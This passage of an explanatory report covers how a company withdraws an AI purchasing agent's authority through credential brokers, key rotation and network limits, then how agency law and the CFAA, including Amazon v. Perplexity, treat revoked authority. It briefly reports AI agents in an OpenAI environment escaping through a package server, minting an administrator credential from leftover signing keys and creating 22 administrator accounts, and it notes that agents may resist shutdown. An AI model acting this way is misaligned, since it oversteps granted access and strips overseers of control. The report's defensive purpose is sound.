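The most direct response is to stop sharing credentials. If the freight service gave the agent and each of the two scripts its own key, the company could cancel only the agent's. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a separate key, held in hardware, for each combination of agent and service, so that a key for the freight service would not work at the supplier's shop.

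The paper's design also gives each key a counter that must rise with every use. If a service receives a number that hasn't risen, it treats the key as copied and revokes it. Nobody has fully built the design, so it is unknown how often this would lock out a legitimate agent.

Separate credentials leave two gaps. An agent that can read another program's key can still use it, and an agent with no key can still ask a program that has one to act on its behalf. Some services issue only one key per customer, so the customer has to separate the key's users itself.

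### Credential brokers

A broker holds the credentials and makes authenticated calls for the agent, so the agent never sees the credentials. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent with an ordinary key can both use it and reveal it. A broker lets the agent use the key without being able to reveal it.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps tokens for outside tools in a vault, away from the environment where the agent's code runs. The agent calls a proxy with a token for its current session, and the proxy fetches the right credential and contacts the service. Anthropic considered giving the agent tokens with narrow permissions instead, but that would have meant guessing what the model could not do with a limited token, and those guesses could become wrong as models improve.

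For revocation, the main advantage of a broker is that it can identify the caller even when the service can't. If all three programs reach the freight service through a broker, the company can block the purchasing agent at the broker without changing the shared key. This requires the broker to identify each caller reliably. If it accepts any program on the same machine, those programs share access just as they would with a shared key. The broker must also receive notice when an agent's authority is withdrawn, because if it kept honouring an old session, it would keep making calls for that agent.

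*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a setup that avoids much of this difficulty by running a separate broker beside each agent. The company can switch off one broker without affecting the others. An attacker who takes over an agent can still send requests through its broker but cannot steal the keys.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. In one experiment, the agent's code successfully called GitHub, a code-hosting service, without receiving the credential. The testers then looked for credentials in places such as the program's settings, common file locations and requests to unrelated sites, and found none. All 16 security checks gave the expected result. One connection failed because the broker sent the key in the wrong part of the request, but the failure exposed no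 credentials.

The maker's sixteen checks are a modest test, and they didn't cover redirected requests or attempts to capture tokens during renewal. On their own 25-point scale, Kenney and colleagues rated the broker as reducing the threat of sending a credential to the wrong site from 20 to 4, but the threat from excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. If the freight key can cancel every shipment the company has, the agent can still cancel them all through the broker.

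*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ties each use of a secret to a specific approved operation. For example, the agent proposes a booking, the authoriser signs that exact booking, and a custodian uses the secret to make it. The paper defines **reusable authority** as the ability to cause more than one operation using a secret or anything derived from it. An agent with a token tied to its own key has reusable authority by this definition. An agent under SUDP has none, so once withdrawn it could at most benefit from approvals already given.

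The protection depends on who approves. A person who has to confirm forty bookings a day may stop reading them. SUDP also allows another agent to be the authoriser, and if that agent signs whatever the purchasing agent proposes, it becomes the confused deputy.

### Limits on network destinations

A company can also restrict which addresses an agent's environment can contact. If the purchasing agent's container cannot reach the freight service, the agent cannot use its key from there, even if the key is still valid. Anthropic treats such limits as part of a hard boundary that holds whatever the model does.

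The boundary covers only the place where the agent runs, so it doesn't restrict the use of a copy of the freight key on another machine. The freight service could accept the key only from the company's network addresses, but an agent elsewhere on that network could still use it.

An agent can also use a permitted destination to reach others. OpenAI's evaluation environment sent requests for software packages to an internal server so that agents wouldn't have to contact the public internet. That server became the agents' main way out of the environment. Pluto Security, a security vendor, reviewed Anthropic's hosted agents and found that the network limits held up under testing. However, customers have to turn the limits on, and the agent's environment can reach some of Anthropic's infrastructure even if it isn't on the customer's list of permitted destinations.

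### Replacing every secret the agent could read

After a withdrawal, the company should replace every secret the agent could have read, even if there is no record that the agent used it. Logs show which keys somebody used, but reading a file may leave no trace. Replacing a key also means nobody has to find its copies. When the freight service stops accepting the old key, every copy stops working, whether it is in a chat, a backup or another agent's memory.

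The list of secrets can be longer than it looks, because one secret may unlock others. Let *S*₀ be the secrets that the agent could read directly. Then repeat this step until it adds nothing new:

***S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ everything that the secrets in *S*ₙ unlock**

Suppose the agent's configuration file contains the freight key and the password to a shared store of secrets. *S*₀ has two members, but *S*₁ includes everything in the store. If the store contains an administrator's key for the payment system, *S*₂ includes whatever that key opens. Retiring an agent that holds one such password can take a week of work, which is a strong practical reason to keep agents away from shared stores.

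If an agent obtains a key that signs other credentials, servers have to stop trusting the key itself, because anyone with the key can make new credentials even after the old ones are cancelled. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents based on a different model from those in the Hugging Face attack found signing-key material that the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to create a new administrator credential, which OpenAI's internal package server accepted.

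Replacing secrets also doesn't remove access that an agent created for itself or for others. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. For the purchasing agent, IT should look for accounts, keys and access rights created under any credential on the list.

Companies often leave exposed secrets in place. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid.

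### Retiring the purchasing agent's freight access

Each defence would change the position of the freight key in a different way:

| Defence | What the company does | What the agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Cancels the agent's own freight key | Read and use a script's key |
| Broker | Tells the broker to refuse the agent | Use a copy of the key from before the broker |
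| Network limits | Blocks the agent's route to the freight service | Use the key from another machine |
| Replacement | Gives the scripts new keys and cancels the old one | Read a new key if it still has access to the files |

Under any of them, the agent could add a line to the shipping list and let the stock-control script make the booking. The company therefore has to deal with the list as well as the key, and the order of the work matters:

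1. Remove the agent's access to the configuration files and the shipping list. If IT replaces the key first, the agent may read the new one.
2. Obtain separate keys for the stock-control and invoicing scripts, and store them in a broker or somewhere else the agent cannot reach.
3. Switch both scripts to their new keys and check that they work.
4. Cancel the old key at the freight service.
5. Review the bookings made with the old key and the lines waiting in the shipping list, and cancel any that no current employee or program can account for.

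The old key keeps working until the fourth step, so the agent can still use any copy it has. If the company suspects an attack, it should cancel the key immediately and accept that both scripts will stop for a while. In an ordinary retirement, a short overlap is probably worth the risk.

IT should also ask the freight service to report any later attempt to use the old key. The attempt might come from the withdrawn agent or from a fourth program that nobody knew was using the key.

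## What agency law says about ended authority, and where it fails for software

If an AI purchasing agent orders pipettes after its authority has ended and the supplier ships them, somebody has to pay. Courts have long faced the same problem with people, such as when a dismissed buyer keeps placing orders. They decide these cases under the law of agency, which applies when one person, the legal agent, acts for another.

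The main American rules are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which summarises the law that courts have made. Restatements aren't statutes, but courts often follow them. Under § 1.01, an agency relationship needs a principal who wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and a person who agrees to do so. A program can't agree in this sense, so the rules don't apply directly to the purchasing agent, but they show how courts would treat a human buyer doing the same job.

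### Actual and apparent authority

A buyer has **actual authority** to place an order if he reasonably believes at that moment, given what the company has told him, that the company wants him to (§ 2.01). He has **apparent authority** if the supplier reasonably believes, because of something the company said or did, that he acts for the company (§ 2.03). H2O's *Apparent Authority*, a page from an open legal casebook, explains that the legal agent's belief matters for actual authority and the third party's for apparent authority.

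Suppose the company dismisses the buyer at ten on Wednesday and he orders pipettes fifteen minutes later. He knows he has lost his job, so he has no actual authority. But the supplier has filled his orders for a year and hasn't heard about the dismissal, so he still has apparent authority and the company must pay. His own assurance that he still worked there wouldn't be enough to give him that authority, because the supplier's belief that he can act for the company has to come from the company's conduct.

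Apparent authority applies to software fairly easily. The company opened the account with the supplier, connected the purchasing agent to it and paid the bills for a year. The supplier can rely on that conduct whether a person or a program chose the pipettes.

Actual authority is harder to apply because it depends on what the legal agent believes. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) writes that determining what an AI agent believes is challenging and controversial. A court could instead ask what the company's instructions and records allowed when the agent placed the order. This test would give a usable answer, but it differs from the Restatement's.

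### How actual authority ends

Section 3.06 lists the ways in which actual authority can end, apart from any that a statute adds. These are the ones that matter for a company's buyer:

| Event | Effect on a human buyer's authority | Does it carry over to the purchasing agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The company revokes it | Ends when he has notice, even if the company had promised him longer (§ 3.10) | Only in part: a message may not stop the program, so the company must also cancel its credentials |
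| He resigns | Ends when the company has notice (§ 3.10) | No: a program that stops working hasn't resigned, and its credentials may still work |
| An agreed end date passes | Ends as agreed (§ 3.09) | Yes: an expiry date in a token does the same job |
| Circumstances change so much that he should realise the company would no longer want him to act | Ends (§ 3.09) | Only in part: a model may notice the change, but the company can't count on it |
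| He dies | Ends (§ 3.07) | Only in part: deleting the program leaves any copies and queued orders |
| The company starts to wind up | Ends, unless the law provides otherwise (§ 3.07) | Yes in principle, but the program may run until someone switches it off |

The notice requirement protects the buyer from a lawsuit for doing what he reasonably thought was his job. If the company posts a letter of dismissal at ten and he has no way of knowing about it until noon, he still has actual authority at eleven. The company must pay for an order he places then and can't claim the money back from him.

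A program has no money or reputation to lose, so it doesn't need that protection, and the company can treat its permission as over from the moment of the decision. But the company can't rely on notice to stop the program, as it usually can with a dismissed human buyer. If someone types "you no longer buy for us" into the purchasing agent's chat, the model may comply in that conversation while a scheduled run keeps ordering until someone cancels its token.

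The rule on changed circumstances requires more judgement from a legal agent. If the laboratory closes for a year, a sensible buyer will stop ordering gloves even if nobody tells them to. An agent built on a language model might read the closure notice and stop too. Instructing the agent to stop and ask in such cases makes sense, as long as the company doesn't treat that as a substitute for cancelling the credentials.

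### Death and loss of capacity

If the company is the principal, the death of the employee who set up the purchasing agent doesn't end the agent's authority. The rules on death matter more when the principal is a private customer, such as a woman whose agent orders her groceries.

A human shopper's actual authority ends when he has notice that the woman he shops for has died (§ 3.07). If she dies on Friday and he buys her groceries on Saturday without knowing, her estate has to pay. If she loses capacity, for example through dementia, his authority ends when he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled that she lacks capacity (§ 3.08). She can sign a document in advance that keeps his authority in force after she loses capacity, or that brings it into force only then.

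These rules depend on the news eventually reaching the legal agent. A human shopper will probably hear from the family or find that nobody answers the door, but a software agent that orders groceries may never receive any such sign. If a court applied the notice rule literally to the software, its authority could last as long as its principal's bank account paid the bills.

Agency law's rules on ended authority carry over badly to software agents used by private customers. It would be better for a customer to name a relative who can stop the agent, and to give the agent credentials that expire unless she or the relative renews them. The document that § 3.08 allows could give the relative the legal power to stop the agent and renew its credentials.

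### When apparent authority ends

Ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. Under § 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the legal agent has actual authority. A letter from the company would end it, and so might a new buyer who introduces herself as the old one's replacement.

This rule carries over well, but a supplier's knowledge is harder to determine when software handles its orders. If the company's login system sent the supplier a revocation signal and the supplier's software ignored it, the supplier would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority. If the signal never arrived, the supplier could still rely on what it knew before.

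A token that still works makes the company's position worse, because the supplier may take it as a sign that the company still approves of the agent. Suppose the company ends the purchasing agent's authority at 10:00, but its own authorisation server issues the agent a new token at 10:30. The supplier could argue that the company has vouched for the agent again. That argument is weaker if the shop itself issued the new token in exchange for a refresh token it gave the agent a year ago, because the company has done nothing new. The supplier would have to rely on the original connection and the company's failure to cancel it.

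The company can also become liable by staying silent. Under § 2.05, a person who knows that others wrongly believe someone is acting for her, and that they may rely on that belief, must take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. If she doesn't, she may have to compensate anyone who justifiably relied on it and lost money. A company whose logs show that a deleted agent is still placing orders should therefore contact the suppliers at once, even if it thinks it never gave them reason to trust the agent.

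### The warranty of authority

Sometimes a legal agent has neither kind of authority. Suppose the dismissed buyer orders a €4,000 centrifuge from a supplier that has never dealt with the company and has only his word that he works there. The company doesn't have to pay, because it did nothing to make the supplier believe him.

The supplier can sue the buyer instead. Under § 6.10, someone who claims to make a contract for another person but has no power to bind that person gives the third party an **implied warranty of authority**. He owes the third party its losses from the breach of that warranty, including the profit it expected from the contract. He isn't liable if the principal later adopts the contract, if he told the third party that he gave no warranty, or if the third party knew that he had no actual authority.

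The warranty applies only when the legal agent can't bind the principal. When the buyer orders pipettes from the regular supplier, his apparent authority binds the company, so the supplier claims payment from the company. The company can then claim against the buyer, who had a duty to act only within his actual authority (§ 8.09).

Two English cases about principals who lost their mental capacity show when apparent authority applies and when the warranty does. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), Nunn had let his wife buy goods from a tradesman on his credit. She kept buying after he became insane, and when he recovered, he refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held that his insanity had ended her authority, but that he had to pay because he had led the tradesman to believe she could buy for him and the tradesman didn't know about his insanity.

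In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), a firm of solicitors defended a lawsuit for Toynbee without knowing that he had been certified to be of unsound mind. When they found out, they told the other side, which had by then spent money on the case. The Court of Appeal ordered the solicitors to pay those costs themselves. They had acted in good faith, but by conducting the case they had warranted that they still had a client who could instruct them.

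The two decisions are hard to reconcile. One explanation is that Nunn himself had dealt with the tradesman, while Yonge's side relied on the solicitors' own conduct. Both courts protected the person who could not have known that the authority had ended.

Toynbee's solicitors would probably not be liable under the Restatement. Under § 3.08, a client's loss of capacity doesn't end his lawyers' actual authority until they have notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. They had no such notice, so they would still have had authority and wouldn't have broken any warranty. Nunn would still have to pay under the Restatement, because the tradesman had no notice.

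The reasoning in *Drew v Nunn* applies to the purchasing agent. The company introduced the agent to its regular supplier, so the company should pay until the supplier learns that the authority has ended. The warranty doesn't carry over, because a program has no money to pay damages. The host that runs the agent is not an obvious substitute, since a host that only supplies computing doesn't claim to make contracts for its customers.

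### Powers given as security

A principal can normally revoke a legal agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. The main exception is a **power given as security**, which protects the interests of its holder or of a third person (§ 3.12). Suppose a company borrows money to buy a laboratory analyser and gives the lender the power to sell the machine if the company stops repaying. Unless they agreed otherwise, the company can't revoke that power, which lasts until the company repays the loan or the lender gives up the power (§ 3.13).

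The purchasing agent does not hold a power given as security, because it buys for the company's benefit and has no interests of its own to protect. A software vendor's contract wouldn't create such a power merely by describing the agent's access as irrevocable.

The exception would matter if the lender used its own agent to sell the analyser through the company's account on an auction site. The company could cancel that agent's credential in seconds, but the lender would still have the legal power to sell, so the company might have to restore the access or compensate the lender.

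### Subagents

In law, a subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the work the legal agent has agreed to do for a principal. Under § 3.15, the legal agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The subagent is a legal agent of both the principal and the legal agent who made the appointment.

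Kolt cites a comment to § 3.15 under which a legal agent may appoint a sub-agent if he reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that she agrees, or if an emergency forces him to protect her interests when he can't reach her. A company that switches on a feature for creating sub-agents has probably agreed to them. It is less clear whether the company has agreed to a sub-agent that its purchasing agent sets up through another service it finds.

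The text of § 3.15 doesn't state what happens to a subagent when the principal dismisses the person who appointed him, but other rules suggest an answer. The subagent is also the principal's legal agent, so she can revoke his authority directly by notifying him. He should also stop if he learns of the dismissal and ought to conclude from it that she no longer wants his help. Until one of these happens, he seems to keep his actual authority.

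Under this rule, the quote-comparing sub-agent would keep its authority until it had notice. A recursive revocation in a database removes everything below the revoked grant at once, without notifying anyone. The database's approach suits software better, because the sub-agent doesn't need protection from an unfair lawsuit and the company gains nothing by waiting.

Agency law also treats the budget-checking sub-agent differently than the delegation graphs do. Purchasing and finance are departments of one company, so they are one principal. When purchasing withdraws its delegation, the company has narrowed the sub-agent's job, and the remaining authority depends on what the company meant to leave in place. The sub-agent would have two principals, each able to revoke its own part of the authority, only if two separate companies shared it.

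### Software as its user's instrument

Under comment e to § 1.04 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, a computer program can't be a principal or a legal agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the purchasing agent has no more legal standing than a fax machine, and its orders are the company's orders.

Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for this position to change as technology does, and that the Restatement cites only one article in support, although earlier articles had argued the opposite. Some scholars compare software to a human legal agent because both have discretion over how to do a task. Others reply that a relationship without consent or judgement on the program's side isn't agency. Kolt suggests that agency could be a matter of degree, so that the case for applying its rules grows stronger as a program becomes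 more autonomous.

A company might like its software to count as a legal agent so that it can deny liability for what the software says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer claimed a discount that the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could get. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024.

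For a withdrawn agent, the choice between the two views can decide who loses money. Suppose someone orders goods in the company's name after the company has ended the authority:

| Who receives the order | If a human buyer placed it | If the law treated the program as a legal agent | If the program is the company's instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular supplier that nobody has warned | The company pays and can claim against the buyer | The company pays and has nobody to claim against | The company pays |
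| A regular supplier that knows the authority has ended | The supplier bears the loss | The supplier bears the loss | The supplier probably bears the loss |
| A new supplier that relies only on what the buyer or program told it | The buyer pays | The supplier bears the loss, because the program can't pay | The company probably pays, because it left its program running |

The last row gives the best argument for the instrument view. If a program were a legal agent, a company could avoid paying by showing that it had ended the program's authority, and the supplier would be left with a claim against the program, which owns nothing. Treating the program as an instrument gives the company a reason to make sure the program has actually stopped. The result is less certain if the company did everything it reasonably could to stop the program and a stray copy placed the order anyway.

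### Many copies and several parties in control

Agency law assumes that a legal agent is one person, so a company can notify a buyer that he has lost his job by telling him once. But ten copies of the AI purchasing agent may run at once, each with its own conversation and memory, and a message to one doesn't reach the others. Kolt cites researchers who point out that a developer can copy a trained system any number of times, and that one platform can deal with billions of people. The number of third parties to warn can grow just as fast, since an agent could contact twenty suppliers in a minute, as many as a human buyer might deal with in a year.

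Agency law also assumes that the principal controls the legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous draft under review for a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes four parties that steer a typical AI agent. The trainer shapes the model, the host adds system instructions, the developer adds prompts and tools, and the user makes requests. The paper concludes that such an agent can't give any one of them the undivided loyalty the law expects.

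An AI agent may not obey a user who revokes its authority, because the user's instructions often rank lowest. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe OpenAI's published rules for its models as of February 2025, under which a model follows the platform's instructions first, then the developer's and then the user's. If a developer had told a shopping agent to complete every open order, the agent might continue despite a user's message to stop. A human shopper's authority would end once he had notice that the user had revoked it, whatever his employer told him. Users of such a service therefore need a way to cut off access that doesn't depend on the model obeying them, such as cancelling its connection at the shop.

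### Three views of the comparison

Kolt uses agency law to identify four problems with AI agents, without arguing that the law applies to them. An agent may have information its principal doesn't, it has to interpret vague instructions, it may not be loyal, and it may pass work on to others. He argues that the usual remedies work poorly on software because pay and punishment don't motivate a program, and people can't easily supervise something that works faster than they do. Programming an agent to value its own money or freedom would make penalties effective, but it would also give the agent an incentive to cheat its principal or resist being shut down.

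Kolt lists ending the relationship as a means of enforcement, but warns that it may be costly in critical settings or that the agent may resist. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary revocation. A cancelled token stops an agent at every service that checks for the cancellation, whether or not penalties would deter it, while a dismissed human buyer can still phone a supplier and persuade it to take one more order. Kolt's worry fits better where an agent whose authority has ended shares its key with programs the company must keep running.

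Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for starting from remedies designed for people. They use agency law to identify harms and software engineering to find ways to avoid them. An agent can act on other systems only through their interfaces, which can require a login, cap spending or reject a request. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to be loyal to the user and to disclose when they are acting for someone.

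In one example, a historian named Marla asks an agent to find works on an obscure theory but sets no price limit. Two sellers' pricing programs have driven the price of a rare book to $24 million, and the agent tries to buy it. The purchase fails because it exceeds her credit limit. If a smaller purchase went through by mistake, she could dispute the charge with her card company.

These safeguards do a lot to prevent extravagant mistakes, but they don't detect that authority has ended. If a purchasing agent whose authority has been withdrawn orders €800 worth of pipettes with a valid token, a familiar delivery address and an account in good standing, the order would pass every check in Marla's story. Desai and Riedl could fairly reply that cancelling the token is an engineering solution too, but cancellation takes time to reach every service, and engineering can't settle who pays for the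 orders that get through in the meantime. Agency law has rules for that, and Desai and Riedl themselves stress that it protects third parties as well as principals.

*Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the comparison between software and legal agents most firmly. It argues that a program can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence, and that fear of a lawsuit doesn't change how it behaves. Nor can a program be a subagent, according to the draft, because it can't be personally liable to the principal or put her interests above those of the company that runs it. The draft proposes holding the provider fully responsible instead. In its main example, an invented literary agency called LitAI uses software to pitch authors' books to publishers, and LitAI, rather than the software, is the author's legal agent.

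The draft is persuasive about the program, but more of agency law still applies than the draft's title suggests. If LitAI is the author's legal agent, she can revoke its authority under § 3.10, and publishers who haven't heard about the revocation may still rely on LitAI's apparent authority. Control by several parties is also less foreign to agency law than the draft suggests. Section 3.16 allows two or more principals to share a legal agent, and a human lawyer has to obey the court's rules as well as her client.

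Making the provider fully responsible also fits the case of LitAI better than that of the purchasing agent. LitAI chose to act for authors and controls the software. The company using the purchasing agent set it up itself, perhaps on a rented model, and then forgot to cancel a refresh token. That company was best placed to prevent the loss and should usually bear it. If the company had properly shut the agent down and the host kept running it, the company would have a good claim against the host, although *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers often limit such claims in their terms of service.

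### Warning third parties and recovering proof of authority

The rules that protect third parties apply best to software, because they don't depend on what the agent is. When a principal has led others to trust an agent and then ends its authority, Section 3.11 doesn't require her to tell them, but if she doesn't, she may have to pay for orders the agent places afterward.

The Institute's second Restatement, from 1958, was more specific about how to give the warning. People who had already begun to deal with the legal agent generally needed individual notice. For everyone else, a suitable public announcement, such as a newspaper advertisement, could be enough. For the purchasing agent, this means contacting every supplier it has ordered from. The message should identify the agent, give the time its authority ended, explain what to do with open orders and name whoever will buy from now on.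 A notice on the company's website wouldn't be enough for the main supplier, which has been taking the agent's orders for a year.

The second Restatement also dealt with documents. If a dismissed legal agent kept a written authority that the principal had meant him to show to others, people who saw it and had no notice of the dismissal could generally still rely on it. A careful principal therefore asked for the document back. An AI agent leaves behind similar proof:

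| What a dismissed buyer might keep | What the purchasing agent might keep | How the company withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| A letter of authority | A token that names the company and the agent | Revokes it with the issuer and tells the services that accept it |
| A company payment card | Payment details stored at the supplier's shop | Has the shop delete them |
| A place on the supplier's list of approved buyers | A registered account or connection | Asks the supplier to remove it |
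| A company email address | A mailbox from which the agent sends orders | Closes it or redirects it to a person |

Once the buyer hands back the only signed letter, he can't show it to anyone, but an AI agent can hand back a token and keep a copy. The company therefore has to cancel the token and directly warn any service that doesn't check for revocation.

If the company does both, a supplier that ships anyway will find it hard to make the company pay. Whether the agent was still allowed to use the supplier's computers is a separate question. Courts have addressed it under computer-access law in cases such as *United States v. Nosal* and *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

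## Computer-access law when permission has been revoked

The main US law on using other people's computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute that Congress first passed in 1984. Its broadest provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond one's authorised access. The law covers practically every computer on the internet. Victims can also sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, as Judge Milan Smith explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), an opinion he wrote for the Ninth Circuit. That court hears federal appeals from California and eight other western states, and has decided most of the relevant cases.

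A court has to decide who accessed the computer and whether they had authorisation. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary for a Harvard law journal, observes that people have rarely argued about the first question. When someone types a password, it is obvious who is logging in. But when the purchasing agent logs in to the supplier's shop, the party accessing it could be the employee who set the agent up, the company, or the host whose servers run the agent. One of them may have permission when another has lost it.

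### Former employees and a colleague's password

In 2004 David Nosal was leaving Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, to start a competing business with some of his colleagues. They wanted the firm's database of more than a million candidates. When two of these colleagues also left, Korn/Ferry cancelled their logins, so they asked Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there, for her username and password. She agreed, and they used her account to enter the database at least three times.

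In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to uphold Nosal's conviction as an accomplice of people who got into a firm's computers with an assistant's help after the firm had revoked their access. The majority held that only the owner of the computers could decide who used them, so the assistant had no power to readmit them. In the court's words, revocation "closes both the front door and the back door". The court also held that the government didn't need to prove that anyone had broken through a technical barrier.

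Judge Reinhardt dissented because he thought either the owner or a legitimate account holder could authorise access, which made the assistant's permission enough. He worried about other people who share passwords. If a bank forbids sharing and a husband gives his wife his password so that she can pay a bill, she seems to be in the same position as Nosal's partners. The majority replied that context matters but gave no rule for separating the two cases.

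Nosal's partners used borrowed access, which still worked after Korn/Ferry cancelled their own logins. They were nevertheless outsiders under the law, because Korn/Ferry had withdrawn its permission from them as people. Cancelling a person's login was enough to make it unlawful for that person to use any other login.

### When users consent and the platform refuses

Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Users gave it their Facebook passwords and permission to use their accounts. In a promotion, Power caused messages to go out to users' friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked one of Power's network addresses, but Power carried on.

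The Ninth Circuit held Power liable in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. After Facebook expressly refused, the users' consent was no longer enough.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)*, finds a rule that fits both cases and avoids the problem Reinhardt raised. The rule distinguishes "neutral" outsiders, whom the owner has neither admitted nor refused, from "banned" ones, whom the owner has specifically shut out. Only neutral outsiders could rely on a user's permission. The wife paying the bill would break the law only if the bank had specifically told her to stay out, and Power would have acted lawfully until it received Facebook's letter.

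This rule suits software that works for users, since a developer could offer a tool without first asking every website. Each website could still refuse later. The drawback is that a platform could use that refusal, backed by criminal law, against a competitor whose tool harms nobody.

### Gates that are up or down

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant accepted money to look up a licence plate in a database. His job entitled him to use the database, but department policy forbade searches for private purposes. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. It described authorisation as a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or can't enter a system or a particular part of it. Under that test, breaking a rule about the purpose of a search doesn't make the access unauthorised.

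The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a dispute about software that collected public profiles. It doubted that anyone could access a page "without authorization" if the page was open to everyone. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court still found later that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

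*Van Buren* is fairly simple to apply when the owner cancels an account, because the cancellation ends authorisation to use it. The case helps much less when the account stays valid and the owner objects only to the software using it. The objection could count as ending that software's authorisation to access the site, as in *Power Ventures*, or as a rule about how an authorised person may use the site.

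### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* of 31 October 2025, Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Browsers normally send websites a label, called a user-agent string, that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it.

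Amazon sued in November. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store during the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied the *Power Ventures* rule to an AI agent before. The order never took effect, because the appeals court paused it on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

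On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It held that Amazon would probably fail because Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal had ended Perplexity's authorisation.

**The path of the traffic.** The court relied on how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
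3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser on the user's own computer sends the resulting request to Amazon and receives the page.

Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the user's computer. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's machines never entered Amazon's. The Assistant couldn't access Amazon in the legal sense either, because the statute punishes "whoever" does so, meaning a person or a company. Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The Restatement similarly calls programs their users' instruments.

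Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers decided what the Assistant did, so its actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Stockopedia reported that Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the June hearing, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then goes in. Tung still joined the August opinion.

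Smith distinguished *Power Ventures*, the obvious obstacle, because the earlier judges had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking the law, its customers might be guilty of helping, and he doubted that Congress meant to make it a crime to shop with an AI browser. Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason, although that law may define access more broadly.

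The path of the traffic is a poor guide to responsibility, although a court can check it without asking what a model intended. If Perplexity moved the browser to a computer in its own data centre, the customer could give the same instruction and Amazon could receive the same order, yet Perplexity might now be accessing Amazon. Wu points out that agents are increasingly moving to their providers' servers, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. The ruling gives the least protection to such agents, which could easily include a purchasing agent that runs on a host's servers.

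The decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court was predicting who would win based on the evidence so far. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. He also left open other kinds of claim, such as tort, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) what the ruling means for customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon could perhaps sue them under the same statute. That claim would be weak under *Van Buren*, because a customer with a valid account has presumably broken a rule about how to shop rather than entered a forbidden area.

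### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December she dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS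 Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

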